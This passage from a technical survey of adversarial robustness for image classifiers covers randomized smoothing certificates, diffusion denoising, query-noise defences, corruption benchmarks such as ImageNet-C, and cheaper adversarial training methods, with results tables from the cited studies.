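An attacker who shifts the image by a vector of length r also shifts the cloud of noisy copies. The proof for two classes uses only the fact that f gives class A on a share pA of the original cloud. The worst case is the classifier that fits this fact and gives class A least often on the shifted cloud.

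Such a classifier has a share 1 − pA of the original cloud to spend on class B, and it should spend it where the shift raises the density of copies the most. For two Gaussian clouds of the same width, the ratio of the new density to the old one depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of the shift, and it grows with that distance. The worst classifier therefore gives class B to everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(pA) from the original image, and the share of class A on the shifted cloud is

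> Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ )

This stays above one half as long as r < σΦ⁻¹(pA). In the example above, a perturbation of length 0.5 could at worst cut the share of class A from 99% to 63%, so the prediction would still be A.

The result has the same form as Ford and colleagues' half-space formula, which is accurate only if f's errors roughly fill a half-space. The guarantee here needs no assumption about the network, because a half-space is the worst case among all possible classifiers. A particular network's true safe distance may be much larger than R.

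### Sampling and its cost

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower confidence bound on pA. They set pB to 1 − pA, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(pA), and abstained if the bound was one half or lower. For each image, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius.

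Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same class, the bound on pA is only 0.99993 and the radius only 3.8σ. A million copies would raise the limit to about 4.35σ.

Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a single graphics processor. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 images takes over 1,500 processor-hours. Predicting without a certificate is much faster. With σ = 0.25 and 100 noisy copies per image, each prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the smoothed classifier was right on 65% of images and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies, each prediction took 15 seconds, and the classifier was right on 69% and abstained on 1%.

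An attacker can exploit abstention with a perturbation slightly shorter than R, which can bring the vote close to a tie. The smoothed classifier's true answer stays the same, but a system that draws a limited number of copies often cannot determine which class is ahead, so it abstains.

### Why the network must train on the same noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the certificate is useful only if the base classifier usually classifies noisy copies correctly, and a network trained on clean images does not. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) smoothed an ordinary ImageNet network. The smoothed network classified 12% of images correctly, and they could certify only 4% at a radius of 0.5. With Gaussian-noise augmentation, the same design reached 70% and 52%. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed ordinary network did no better than chance.

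Other kinds of noise also require training with noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares methods for the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. With uniform noise at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 69.8% with noise in training and 10.2% without it.

The noise level in training also needs to match the level at prediction time. Cohen and colleagues held the prediction noise at σ = 0.50 and varied the training noise. Certified accuracy fell when the two levels differed, and too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much. This is probably because noisy copies of an image lie in a thin shell around it. On ImageNet, the shell's radius is about 97 for σ = 0.25 and 194 for σ = 0.50, so training at one level includes almost no examples like those at the other.

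### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size. Cohen and colleagues measured it on 500 ImageNet images and trained a separate ResNet-50 at each noise level. The column for radius 0 shows clean accuracy.

| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
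| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

A perturbation of length 1.0 could take one pixel from black to white or change 1,000 pixels by eight brightness steps each. The zeros appear because sampling limits the radius that can be certified to 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.9 for σ = 0.50. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image, so clean accuracy falls from 67% to 44%. PixelDP had certified 16% at a radius of 0.5.

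Apart from the small sampling error, these figures are lower bounds on robustness, so a better attack cannot reduce them.

### Attacking the smoothed classifier during training

Noise augmentation prepares the base classifier for noisy copies of clean images, but an attacker makes the system vote on noisy copies of a perturbed image. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) therefore combined the two training methods. Their attack, SmoothAdv, searches for the perturbed image x′ within an ℓ2 budget that maximises

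> −log( average over δ of F(x′ + δ) )

where F is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Cohen and colleagues had attacked a similar-looking quantity, the average of −log F(x′ + δ), with little success. Suppose there are only two noisy copies. One perturbation gives them correct-class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001, and another gives 0.4 and 0.4. The average of the logarithms is worse for the first (3.5 compared with 0.9), because one copy has a huge loss. But the average probability is 0.45 for the first and 0.40 for the second, so the second does more damage to the smoothed classifier. SmoothAdv prefers the second.

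For each training image, Salman and colleagues drew between one and eight noise vectors and took a few steps of PGD or a similar attack to find x′. They then trained the network on x′ plus each of the same noise vectors. The certification procedure stayed the same, so the guarantee does not depend on how well the attack works. The table shows the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at each radius.

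| Training | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | 61% | 43% | 22% | 13% | 7% |
| Gaussian noise and SmoothAdv | 73% | 58% | 38% | 29% | 18% |

On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5 and from 9% to 17% at 3.5. Training on ImageNet used only one noise vector per image, which makes the two loss functions identical. The gain there must therefore come from training on attacks and noise together, not from the better loss function.

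Clean accuracy sometimes fell a little. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably lower certified accuracy than SmoothAdv at every radius, because it trains the network on perturbed images without the noise. On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy of Salman and colleagues' classifiers was higher than the accuracy that Cohen and colleagues' classifiers kept under a SmoothAdv attack. The combined training therefore made the classifiers more robust, rather than only making their robustness easier to prove.

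### Removing the noise with a diffusion model

A developer can also leave the classifier unchanged and remove the noise before classification. In 2020, Salman and colleagues trained a denoising network and put it in front of an ordinary ImageNet classifier. This raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 4% to 33%, well below the 52% of a noise-trained classifier. They also used the method on four commercial image-recognition services whose internals they could not see. Gu and Rigazio's denoising autoencoder had failed when they attacked it together with the classifier. Salman and colleagues' certificate covers the two networks together, and their denoiser has to remove only the random noise, not the attacker's perturbation.

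Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually turning random noise into a picture, are much better denoisers. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022). Such a model learns to recover a clean image x from √α·x plus noise of variance 1 − α, for many values of α. Their method uses the α for which (1 − α)/α = σ², multiplies the noisy copy by √α, denoises it in a single step and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The table shows the best certified accuracy on ImageNet for the three approaches.

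| Radius | Noise training | Noise training and SmoothAdv | Diffusion denoising |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 49% | 56% | 71.1% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 37% | 38.1% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 28% | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 20% | 13.1% |

Clean accuracy was 82.8% at σ = 0.25, 77.1% at 0.50 and 60.0% at 1.00, compared with 88.6% for the classifier on its own.

Carlini and colleagues attribute the weak result at a radius of 3 to the denoiser, which tends to invent content from the wrong class at large noise levels. Their sample size may also have contributed. They drew 10,000 copies per ImageNet image, a tenth of what Cohen and colleagues drew. At the same error rate, a certificate for radius 3 with σ = 1 allows only three of 10,000 copies (0.03%) to be classified differently, compared with about 0.1% of 100,000 copies.

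Running the full multi-step diffusion process gave sharper pictures but lower accuracy, because each step adds fresh noise and the model fills in details that were not in the original. Training the denoiser on many noise levels helped. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, an ordinary classifier correctly labeled 72.3% of images cleaned by a standard diffusion model, which trains on many noise levels, but only 60.1% of images cleaned by a denoiser trained at σ = 0.5 alone.

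The ImageNet comparison favours diffusion denoising because its classifier had learned from a larger collection of images. A fairer test, with a diffusion model and a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10, gave 55.7% at a radius of 0.5, slightly below SmoothAdv's 58%. Briefly training the classifier on denoised images raised this to 63.8%. The method still depends on training with Gaussian noise, but this training takes place in the diffusion model, a separate network that a developer can reuse with any classifier and at any noise level.

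### Work since 2023

Later researchers combined these approaches. *DiffSmooth* (2023) pairs diffusion denoising with classifiers already trained for smoothing, and reports higher certified accuracy than eight earlier methods. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) adds adversarial training against the denoiser's own errors and reports the best results yet for diffusion-based smoothing. Its comparisons also show that diffusion is not always best. On MNIST at σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.75, a pretrained diffusion denoiser reached 90.2% certified accuracy, while SmoothMix, a training method designed for smoothing, reached 96.9%. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses the input image to guide the denoising and improves clean accuracy on ImageNet.

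Some work in 2026 has aimed to reduce the amount of sampling needed. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* replaces much of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near the image. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and almost ten times the speed. *RRISE* proposes a learned estimator of the radius, so that a new image no longer needs thousands of passes through the network.

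### Weak guarantees for ℓ∞ budgets

Gaussian smoothing gives much weaker guarantees against the ℓ∞ attacks used in most tests of adversarial training. Changing each of n input values by ε gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε√n, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√n. Cohen and colleagues proved that for every perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with the same vote shares produces a smoothed classifier that changes its answer, so the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius in either norm.

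On ImageNet, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. With 100,000 copies, σ would have to be at least 3.2, over three times the full range from black to white. Cohen and colleagues certified 12% of images at a radius of 3, which corresponds to an ℓ∞ budget of about 2/255.

CIFAR-10 images have fewer values, so the loss is smaller. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and at 1.75 certified accuracy was 10% with noise training and 24% with SmoothAdv. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 44% accuracy under AutoAttack at this budget, although that figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy and the certified figures are lower bounds. Smoothing did well at small ℓ∞ budgets. At 2/255, Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 63.8% for the best competing certified defence they list.

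Higher resolution does not by itself weaken the ℓ∞ guarantee. Cohen and colleagues showed how to turn a smoothed classifier for small images into one for images with twice as many pixels per side. The new classifier uses twice the noise level and has twice the ℓ2 radius. Since √n also doubles, the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. But this works only if the larger image is still recognisable under the stronger noise, which depends on neighbouring pixels carrying much the same information.

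### Noise that only hinders black-box attackers

Some defences add noise at prediction time without taking a vote, and they give no guarantee. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) adds one random noise vector to each query and returns the network's output for the noisy query. A black-box attacker often estimates a gradient by comparing the outputs for x and x + μu, where u is a random direction and μ is a small step size. If the defender adds noise of size ν larger than μ to each query, the difference between the outputs comes mostly from the noise. The attacker can take larger steps, but this makes the gradient estimate less accurate.

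The defender needs enough noise to confuse the attacker but not so much that ordinary users get wrong answers. Briefly training an existing network on Gaussian noise lets the defender add more noise before ordinary users get wrong answers. Qin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, up to 10,000 queries per image, and attackers who could average several answers to the same query. NES is an attack that estimates gradients from queries.

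| Defence | Clean accuracy | NES attacks that failed | Square Attacks that failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96.6% | 1% | 2% |
| Query noise, ν = 0.02 | 93.6% | 5% | 11.6% |
| Noise training and query noise, ν = 0.05 | 92.4% | 51.6% | 37.8% |
| Adversarial training | 89.5% | 80.7% | 49.9% |
| Adversarial training and query noise, ν = 0.05 | 87.4% | 84.2% | 73.0% |

With noise training, the defender could use two and a half times as much query noise and lose only another 1.2 points of clean accuracy. Adversarial training alone still stopped these two attacks more often, and adding query noise made it stronger.

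Qin and colleagues argue that averaging answers gives an attacker only limited help. In their tests, that was true of NES but less so of Square Attack. Averaging ten answers cut Square Attack's failure rate from 30.1% to 12.1%, with query noise of 0.02 and a fixed limit of 10,000 queries. An attacker who has the network's parameters doesn't need queries and can average gradients over simulated noise, as Athalye and colleagues did. Qin and colleagues also point out that the majority vote in randomised smoothing can help a black-box attacker, because it gives steadier answers from which to estimate a gradient. The certificate still holds against that attacker, whereas single-query noise only raises the number of queries an attack is likely to need.

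## From 2019: both methods tested on naturally corrupted images

Most image damage comes from ordinary causes, such as sensor noise in poor light, an unfocused lens or fog hiding part of a scene, rather than from an attacker. In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich published standard test sets for such damage. Researchers who tested both training methods on them reached conflicting conclusions, largely because they used different perturbation sizes, noise levels and versions of the test images.

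### The corruption benchmarks

The 15 types of damage in ImageNet-C fall into four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption at five severities each, producing 75 damaged versions of every ImageNet validation image. CIFAR-10-C does the same for the CIFAR-10 test images. To calculate the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C, researchers divide a model's errors on each type by AlexNet's, then average the results. CIFAR-10 has no standard AlexNet baseline, so researchers either divide by the errors of an ordinary network or report plain average accuracy.

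This choice can reverse a result. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) found that adversarial training raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 77.3% to 81.0% but worsened the mean corruption error from 100 to 108. Dividing by the ordinary network's error rates gives a lot of weight to the corruption types on which that network makes few errors. On images with altered brightness, adversarial training raised the error rate from 5.1% to 13.0%, for a score of 255. On shot noise, it lowered the error rate from 32.3% to 17.3%, for a score of 53.

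Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions and ask researchers to disclose it if they do. Gaussian-noise augmentation goes against this advice because Gaussian noise is one of the 15 types. Many researchers therefore also report results without the three noise types. The test sets also include four extra types meant for tuning, and *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) counts all 19, so averages from different papers are not always comparable.

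### Low and high frequencies

Ford and colleagues had found that both methods help with noise but hurt with fog and low contrast. Yin and colleagues tried to explain this with the Fourier transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image and carry its broad areas of light and colour. High-frequency waves carry edges and fine texture. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, while Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so relative to the image it mostly disturbs the high ones. Blur removes high frequencies, and fog and contrast changes mainly affect low ones.

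Yin and colleagues suspected that both methods make a network rely less on high frequencies and more on low ones. They added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images, always with an ℓ2 norm of 4, and measured the error rate at each frequency. An ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Noise augmentation and adversarial training both made the network much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest. They then tested the networks on random noise of a fixed norm, filtered to a chosen frequency band. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the other two when the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, but far more when the noise was high-frequency.

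They also trained a network behind a filter that removes high frequencies, with no noise or attacks. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severities.

| Type of damage | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | High frequencies removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 74.5% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% | 89.3% |
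| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 81.9% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 69.2% |

The filter alone produced the same pattern of gains and losses as the two training methods. On ImageNet, a filter that removed the lowest frequencies had the opposite effect, raising accuracy on fog from 57.2% to 64.6% and lowering accuracy on Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 39.8%.

A network that ignores high frequencies also loses some accuracy on clean images, because fine detail carries information about the class. Yin and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet images filtered to leave only high-frequency patterns that people can barely see, and it still reached over 50% accuracy.

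The frequency explanation works less well for low-frequency corruptions such as fog. Training on noise with the same frequency profile as fog cut accuracy on the most severe fog from 74.3% to 46.3%, even though it made the network more robust to single low-frequency waves. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies, where images have little energy, but cannot ignore low ones without losing most of the image. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) add that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its dataset and architecture as well as its training.

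### Tuned noise on ImageNet

Ford and colleagues had seen only modest gains from noise on ImageNet. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) reported much larger gains in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, adding noise to only half the images in each batch, and they tuned σ.

The best σ was about 0.5, half the range from black to white. This is stronger than any Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, where σ runs from 0.08 to 0.38. The table compares Gaussian-noise training with two more elaborate methods. One trains on photographs redrawn in other artistic styles, and the other, AugMix, blends the results of several random chains of simple operations such as rotation. The methods in the bottom two rows use learned noise.

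| Training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Stylised images | 74.6% | 45.2% | 46.6% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |
| Gaussian noise, five values of σ | 76.1% | 49.2% | 45.2% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Adversarial noise | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial noise with local patterns, and stylised images | 74.1% | 52.6% | 50.6% |

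Training with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5 beat AugMix over all 15 corruption types but trailed it by 3.3 points when the noise types were excluded. On the remaining types, it still gained 4.8 points over ordinary training, so much of the benefit carried over to corruptions the network had not trained on. Drawing σ from the five values that ImageNet-C uses helped less on the non-noise types. Rusak and colleagues also trained with speckle noise, which is not among the 15 types, and reached 46.4% on the full benchmark, more than training on stylised images achieved.

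### Learning the most harmful noise

The adversarial noise in the table comes from a small second network, the generator, which turns random normal numbers into a noise pattern. Rusak and colleagues trained the generator to raise the classifier's loss and the classifier to lower it:

> minimise over θ [ the maximum over φ of [ the average over (x, y) and over δ ~ p_φ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] ]

Here φ denotes the generator's parameters and p_φ the distribution of its noise. The objective combines the two methods. It includes a maximum, as in adversarial training, but over noise distributions, and the loss inside it is an average over random draws, as in Gaussian-noise augmentation. The generator does not take the image as input, treats every pixel independently and must produce noise of a fixed ℓ2 length. It can learn, for example, whether a few large changes do more harm than many small ones,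 but it cannot tailor the noise to the weak direction of a particular image.

Even so, the learned noise is much more harmful than Gaussian noise. The median length needed to make an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassify an image was 39.0 for Gaussian noise and 16.2 for the learned noise. Rusak and colleagues then trained new generators against two defended classifiers. The median length of learned noise needed for misclassification was 31.8 for the classifier trained on Gaussian noise and 95.4 for the one trained on adversarial noise.

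A classifier that trains only against the current generator can forget earlier kinds of noise. The researchers therefore left half the images in each batch clean, added noise from the current generator to 30%, and added noise from saved copies of earlier generators to the other 20%. Without the earlier generators, accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 51.1% to 48.9%.

On damage other than noise, adversarial noise training beat well-tuned Gaussian noise by only 0.6 points. A version in which neighbouring pixels could vary together helped with snow but averaged 47.0% accuracy over the non-noise types, about the same as Gaussian noise. Adversarial noise training also protected little better than Gaussian noise against deliberate attacks. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step, accuracy was 18.1% after ordinary training, 28.1% with Gaussian noise, 28.6% with adversarial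 noise and 58.5% with adversarial training.

### A much smaller radius for adversarial training

Adversarial training did badly in the same study. Rusak and colleagues tested two adversarially trained ImageNet networks that other researchers had published. One had 29.1% accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 39.2% for an ordinary network of the same design. The other had 35.0%, compared with 45.0% for its ordinary counterpart.

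Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, argued that such networks had been trained with too large a perturbation radius. Developers had chosen the radius to resist attacks, but a large radius reduces accuracy on clean images, which also lowers accuracy on corrupted images. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a range of radii. With the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 73.8%, slightly below the 74.6% of ordinary training. With 1/255 it was 82.7%. The best ℓ2 radius was 0.1, at 83.4%, while the usual 0.5 gave 79.4%. At the small radii a one-step attack was enough, so training took only about twice the computation of ordinary training.

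An ℓ2 budget of 0.1 is tiny compared with the corruptions in the test, most of which move an image by between 1 and 13. Kireev and colleagues cite Ford and colleagues' finding that, for Gaussian noise, moving the nearest errors further away also makes errors rarer at larger distances.

The best radius depended on the type of corruption. Accuracy was highest with a radius of 0.5 on impulse noise and 0.05 to 0.08 on frost. On fog, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 86.7% with a radius of 0.01 and to 77.5% with 0.1. A smaller radius therefore reduces the trade-off that Yin and colleagues described but does not remove it.

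### Overfitting to one noise level

Kireev and colleagues also found a weakness in Gaussian-noise augmentation, which they call σ-overfitting. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, adding noise of σ = 0.05 to every image, and then measured its loss at noise levels from 0 to 0.1. The loss was lowest just below 0.05 and rose on both sides, so the network did worse on weaker noise than on the training noise.

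This happens because the noisy copies of an image lie in a thin shell around it, and the training objective does not cover the space inside the shell. Adversarial training covers every perturbation up to a set size, and Kireev and colleagues did not see this effect with it.

Their remedy, which Rusak and colleagues had also used, was to add noise to only half the images in each batch. The table compares the schemes on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The third column is the average over the 12 types of damage other than noise.

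| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C without noise types | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100-C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 80.1% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Noise on all images | 92.5% | 80.5% | 79.4% | 86.4% | 46.7% |
| Noise on half the images | 93.2% | 85.0% | 83.9% | 83.8% | 55.2% |
| Adversarial, small ℓ2 budget | 93.6% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 48.4% |

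Adversarial training clearly beat adding Gaussian noise to every training image, but it did not beat adding noise to half of them. Kireev and colleagues set the half-noise result aside because Gaussian noise is one of the corruptions in the test, but the two methods are level on CIFAR-10 even when the noise corruptions are excluded. On ImageNet-100, the half-noise method led by almost seven points on average, though that average includes the noise corruptions. Its accuracy on clean images was 2.5 points lower than that of adversarial training.

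Mixing in clean images does not completely prevent σ-overfitting. On ImageNet-100, the half-noise network's loss was about 1.6 times as high at σ = 0.2 as at σ = 0.45. Drawing a new σ for each image, as Ford and colleagues did, is another way to cover the noise levels in between.

Kireev and colleagues also extended the attack from the pixels to the outputs of the network's inner layers, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C to 84.1%. Adding this form of adversarial training to the strongest version of AugMix raised its accuracy from 88.6% to 89.6%, so adversarial training can help even when a network is already trained on varied image operations.

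### Attempts to keep clean accuracy

Noise on the whole image hides fine detail everywhere. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) adds noise only to a square patch at a random position, so the network sees some fine detail in each image but cannot depend on any one part of it. A patch that covers the whole image gives ordinary noise augmentation. A small patch with very strong noise is close to Cutout, an existing method that blanks out a square and tends to improve clean accuracy.

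On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 96.2% with ordinary training, 94.1% with Gaussian noise and 96.6% with Patch Gaussian. On corruptions other than noise, Patch Gaussian lowered the error to 86% of the ordinary network's, while Gaussian noise left it almost unchanged at 99.5%. Patch Gaussian did less well on ImageNet. It reduced a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76.4% to 76.0%, and the network's 43.6% accuracy on ImageNet-C was well below the 49.4% that Rusak and colleagues later got by adding tuned noise to whole images.

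Noise-consistency training takes the classification loss from the clean image and uses the noisy copies only to keep the predictions stable. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis (2021), in *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, minimise

> L(θ, x, y) + λ × [ the average over σ and δ of D( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) ]

where p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two such lists agree, and σ varies uniformly between 0 and σ_max. For small noise, the average is approximately

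> (σ_max²/6) Σₖ pₖ ‖∇ₓ log pₖ‖²

This is a slope penalty like Bishop's, again proportional to the square of the noise level, and it does not involve the true label.

On CIFAR-10, the method had 93.6% clean accuracy, compared with 91.6% for plain augmentation with the same noise and 94.3% for ordinary training. Its accuracy on impulse, shot and speckle noise was 90.9%, compared with 89.9% for plain augmentation. Part of the gain may come from including clean images in training, because the plain version used none. The paper also reports accuracy 11.6 points higher than adversarial training on these noise types, but the adversarial training used a budget of 8/255, eight times the best ℓ∞ budget that Kireev and colleagues found for corruptions.

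### Why the studies disagree

The choice of radius explains most of the claims that adversarial training harms corruption robustness, at least on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-100, the best small radius raised accuracy by less than one point, so tuning the radius there prevents the harm but adds little benefit.

The measured benefit of noise augmentation also depends on the version of the benchmark. Ford and colleagues had tested on uncompressed images rather than the published JPEG files. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues tested the same ResNet-50 networks on both. Gaussian noise lowered the mean corruption error by 10% on the uncompressed images but only 2% on the published files, although the uncompressed set also lacks three of the corruption types. Rusak and colleagues gained ten points of accuracy on the published files, so a large benefit is possible despite compression. They used stronger noise,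 kept half of each batch clean and started from a trained network.

When both methods are tuned, noise augmentation works better than adversarial training against noise and, on the larger photographs of ImageNet, probably against natural corruptions overall. On CIFAR-10, the two perform about equally on corruptions other than noise. More varied augmentation often beats both. In tests by Yin and colleagues, AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image operations that its developers had tuned only for accuracy on clean images, reached 86.1% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 82.9% for Gaussian noise. It also improved accuracy on the fog and contrast corruptions.

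### Large pretrained models

The benchmarks have since become less informative. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that models now train on huge collections of web images, which already contain blur, noise and JPEG artefacts. A high score on ImageNet-C may show only that a model has seen such damage before. *DINOv3* (2025) compared large pretrained image networks on ImageNet-C, and the DINOv3 network, with only a linear classifier trained on top, was the most robust.

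Li and colleagues therefore built a test from six artificial distortions that rarely appear on the web, such as images made of small tiles or overlaid with geometric shapes. They tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Scores varied far more than on ImageNet-C, and the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) uses 49 types of corruption to test models that answer questions about images. Both benchmarks compare finished models that differ in size, data and design, so they don't isolate the effect of either training method.

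Smaller experiments in 2026 suggest that noise still helps, but mainly against damage similar to that used in training. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) describes fine-tuning a vision transformer on 10,000 noisy or blurred ImageNet images. Accuracy rose on the kind of damage used in training, especially when that damage was severe, but not on the other kind, and it barely changed on clean images. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026), which adds noise inside the network, also reports little transfer between types of natural damage, except to some extent among those that add noise or change brightness.

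The best noise level depends on the images. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) reports that adding noise to as little as 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images greatly reduced the loss on noisy test images, but that σ = 0.5 was too strong. Rusak and colleagues had found that σ = 0.5 worked best on ImageNet, probably because objects in its larger photographs cover many more pixels and stay recognisable under stronger noise.

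## From 2019: cheaper adversarial training and two kinds of overfitting

By 2019 the main obstacle to adversarial training was the computation it required. The seven-step PGD training of Mądry and colleagues took about four days for CIFAR-10 on one graphics processor, and two teams that trained against PGD on ImageNet used 53 and 128 processors. Researchers soon found versions that needed much less computation, and in the process they discovered two ways adversarial training can fail, one sudden and one gradual.

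### Where the cost comes from

Nearly all the computation in training goes into forward and backward passes. A forward pass runs a batch of images through the network and computes the loss. A backward pass then works back through the layers to compute gradients. Each attack step and each weight update takes one forward and one backward pass. Drawing noise, taking signs and clipping add almost no computation.

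| Training | Pairs of passes for the attack | Pairs for the weight update | Total per batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, or with added noise | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| PGD, K steps | K | 1 | K + 1 |

### Reusing one gradient

The backward pass for the weight update already runs through almost the whole network, so for little extra work it can also give the gradient with respect to the image. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, built a training method on this:

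1. Take a batch of images and add the current perturbation.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass to get the gradients for both the weights and the images.
3. Update the weights, move each perturbation by ε along the signs of its gradient, and clip it to the budget.
4. Repeat this m times on the same batch, then go on to the next batch and start from the last perturbation.

The trainer also divides the number of epochs (passes through the training set) by m, so the total computation stays close to that of ordinary training. With m = 8, the network trains on each batch eight times in a row but goes through the dataset an eighth as many times. The attack is always slightly out of date, because its gradient comes from the weights before their latest update.

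The table shows results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under PGD, 20 steps | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 13 hours |
| "Free", m = 2 | 91.5% | 33.9% | 14 hours |
| "Free", m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.8% | 13 hours |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 45.8% | 90 hours |

On ImageNet, "free" training was faster than training on two-step PGD but gave lower accuracy. With a budget of 4/255, a ResNet-50 trained for "free" in 50 hours had 31.8% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD. Training on two-step PGD took 174 hours and gave 36.3%, with higher clean accuracy too. Shafahi and colleagues nearly closed the gap in robust accuracy by using "free" training on a larger network, which reached 36.0% but took 2.4 times as long to train as the "free" ResNet-50.

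### One step from a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that "free" training works mainly because each attack starts from a nonzero perturbation. So they went back to FGSM training and changed only the starting point and the step size. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, tested with 50-step PGD and ten restarts.

| Starting point of the training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Under PGD |
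| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Perturbation from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.0% | 42.4% |
| Random point within the budget | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random point within the budget | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random point within the budget | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

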